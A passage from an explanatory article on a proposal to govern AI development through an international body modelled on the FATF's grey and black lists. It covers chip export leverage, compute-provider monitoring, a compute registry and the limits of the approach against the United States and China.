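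The FATF reviews a country's laws and regulators and puts those with serious weaknesses on a grey or black list. Banks then check customers from listed countries more closely or stop doing business there, because mistakes can lead to huge fines. Trager's AI body would similarly list countries that failed to require outside safety tests, or that let companies use AI to build more advanced AI without strict supervision. The Netherlands could refuse to export its chip-making machines to listed countries, and South Korea could do the same with its memory chips.

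Companies that rent out computing power would do some of the monitoring by looking for suspicious activity on their own systems and reporting it, as banks do, according to Actualno's *„Сив списък“ за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of the article. A global compute registry could follow. One weakness is that some of the largest developers, including Google and Meta, own their data centres, so they could be responsible for reporting their own violations.

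Trager thinks governments could build such a body within months. Shlomit Wagman, who helped design and evaluate the FATF's standards, also recommends the model in Fortune (2026), arguing that it changed behaviour on a large scale without waiting decades for governments to ratify a treaty. The FATF has persuaded governments to pass laws, but results in practice have been weaker. In 2022 it reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory rules, up from 36 per cent ten years earlier. But almost all the countries it had assessed still had low or moderate ratings for getting banks and other businesses to prevent financial crime.

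The method also works better on countries that need access to the system than on the country at its centre. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but did not put it on either list. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. Other governments could hardly stop using the dollar in response, and they might find it almost as difficult to give up American AI.

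Trager would offer the United States and China permanent places in a core group that decides by consensus. They would still have to follow the standards, but either could presumably block its own listing. He argues that if they stayed out, their companies would still want to sell to Europe, India and Japan, and would have to meet the standards to do so. That pressure could influence products sold abroad much more than it could influence a secret government project.

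Trager accepts that the body he proposes could not stop such projects without chip tracking and on-site inspections. The threat of losing access may be enough for states that rent foreign chips or buy foreign models. The United States and China would need inspections that each can trust. The compute registry would be a useful start, because inspectors need to know how many chips there should be before they can tell how many are missing.
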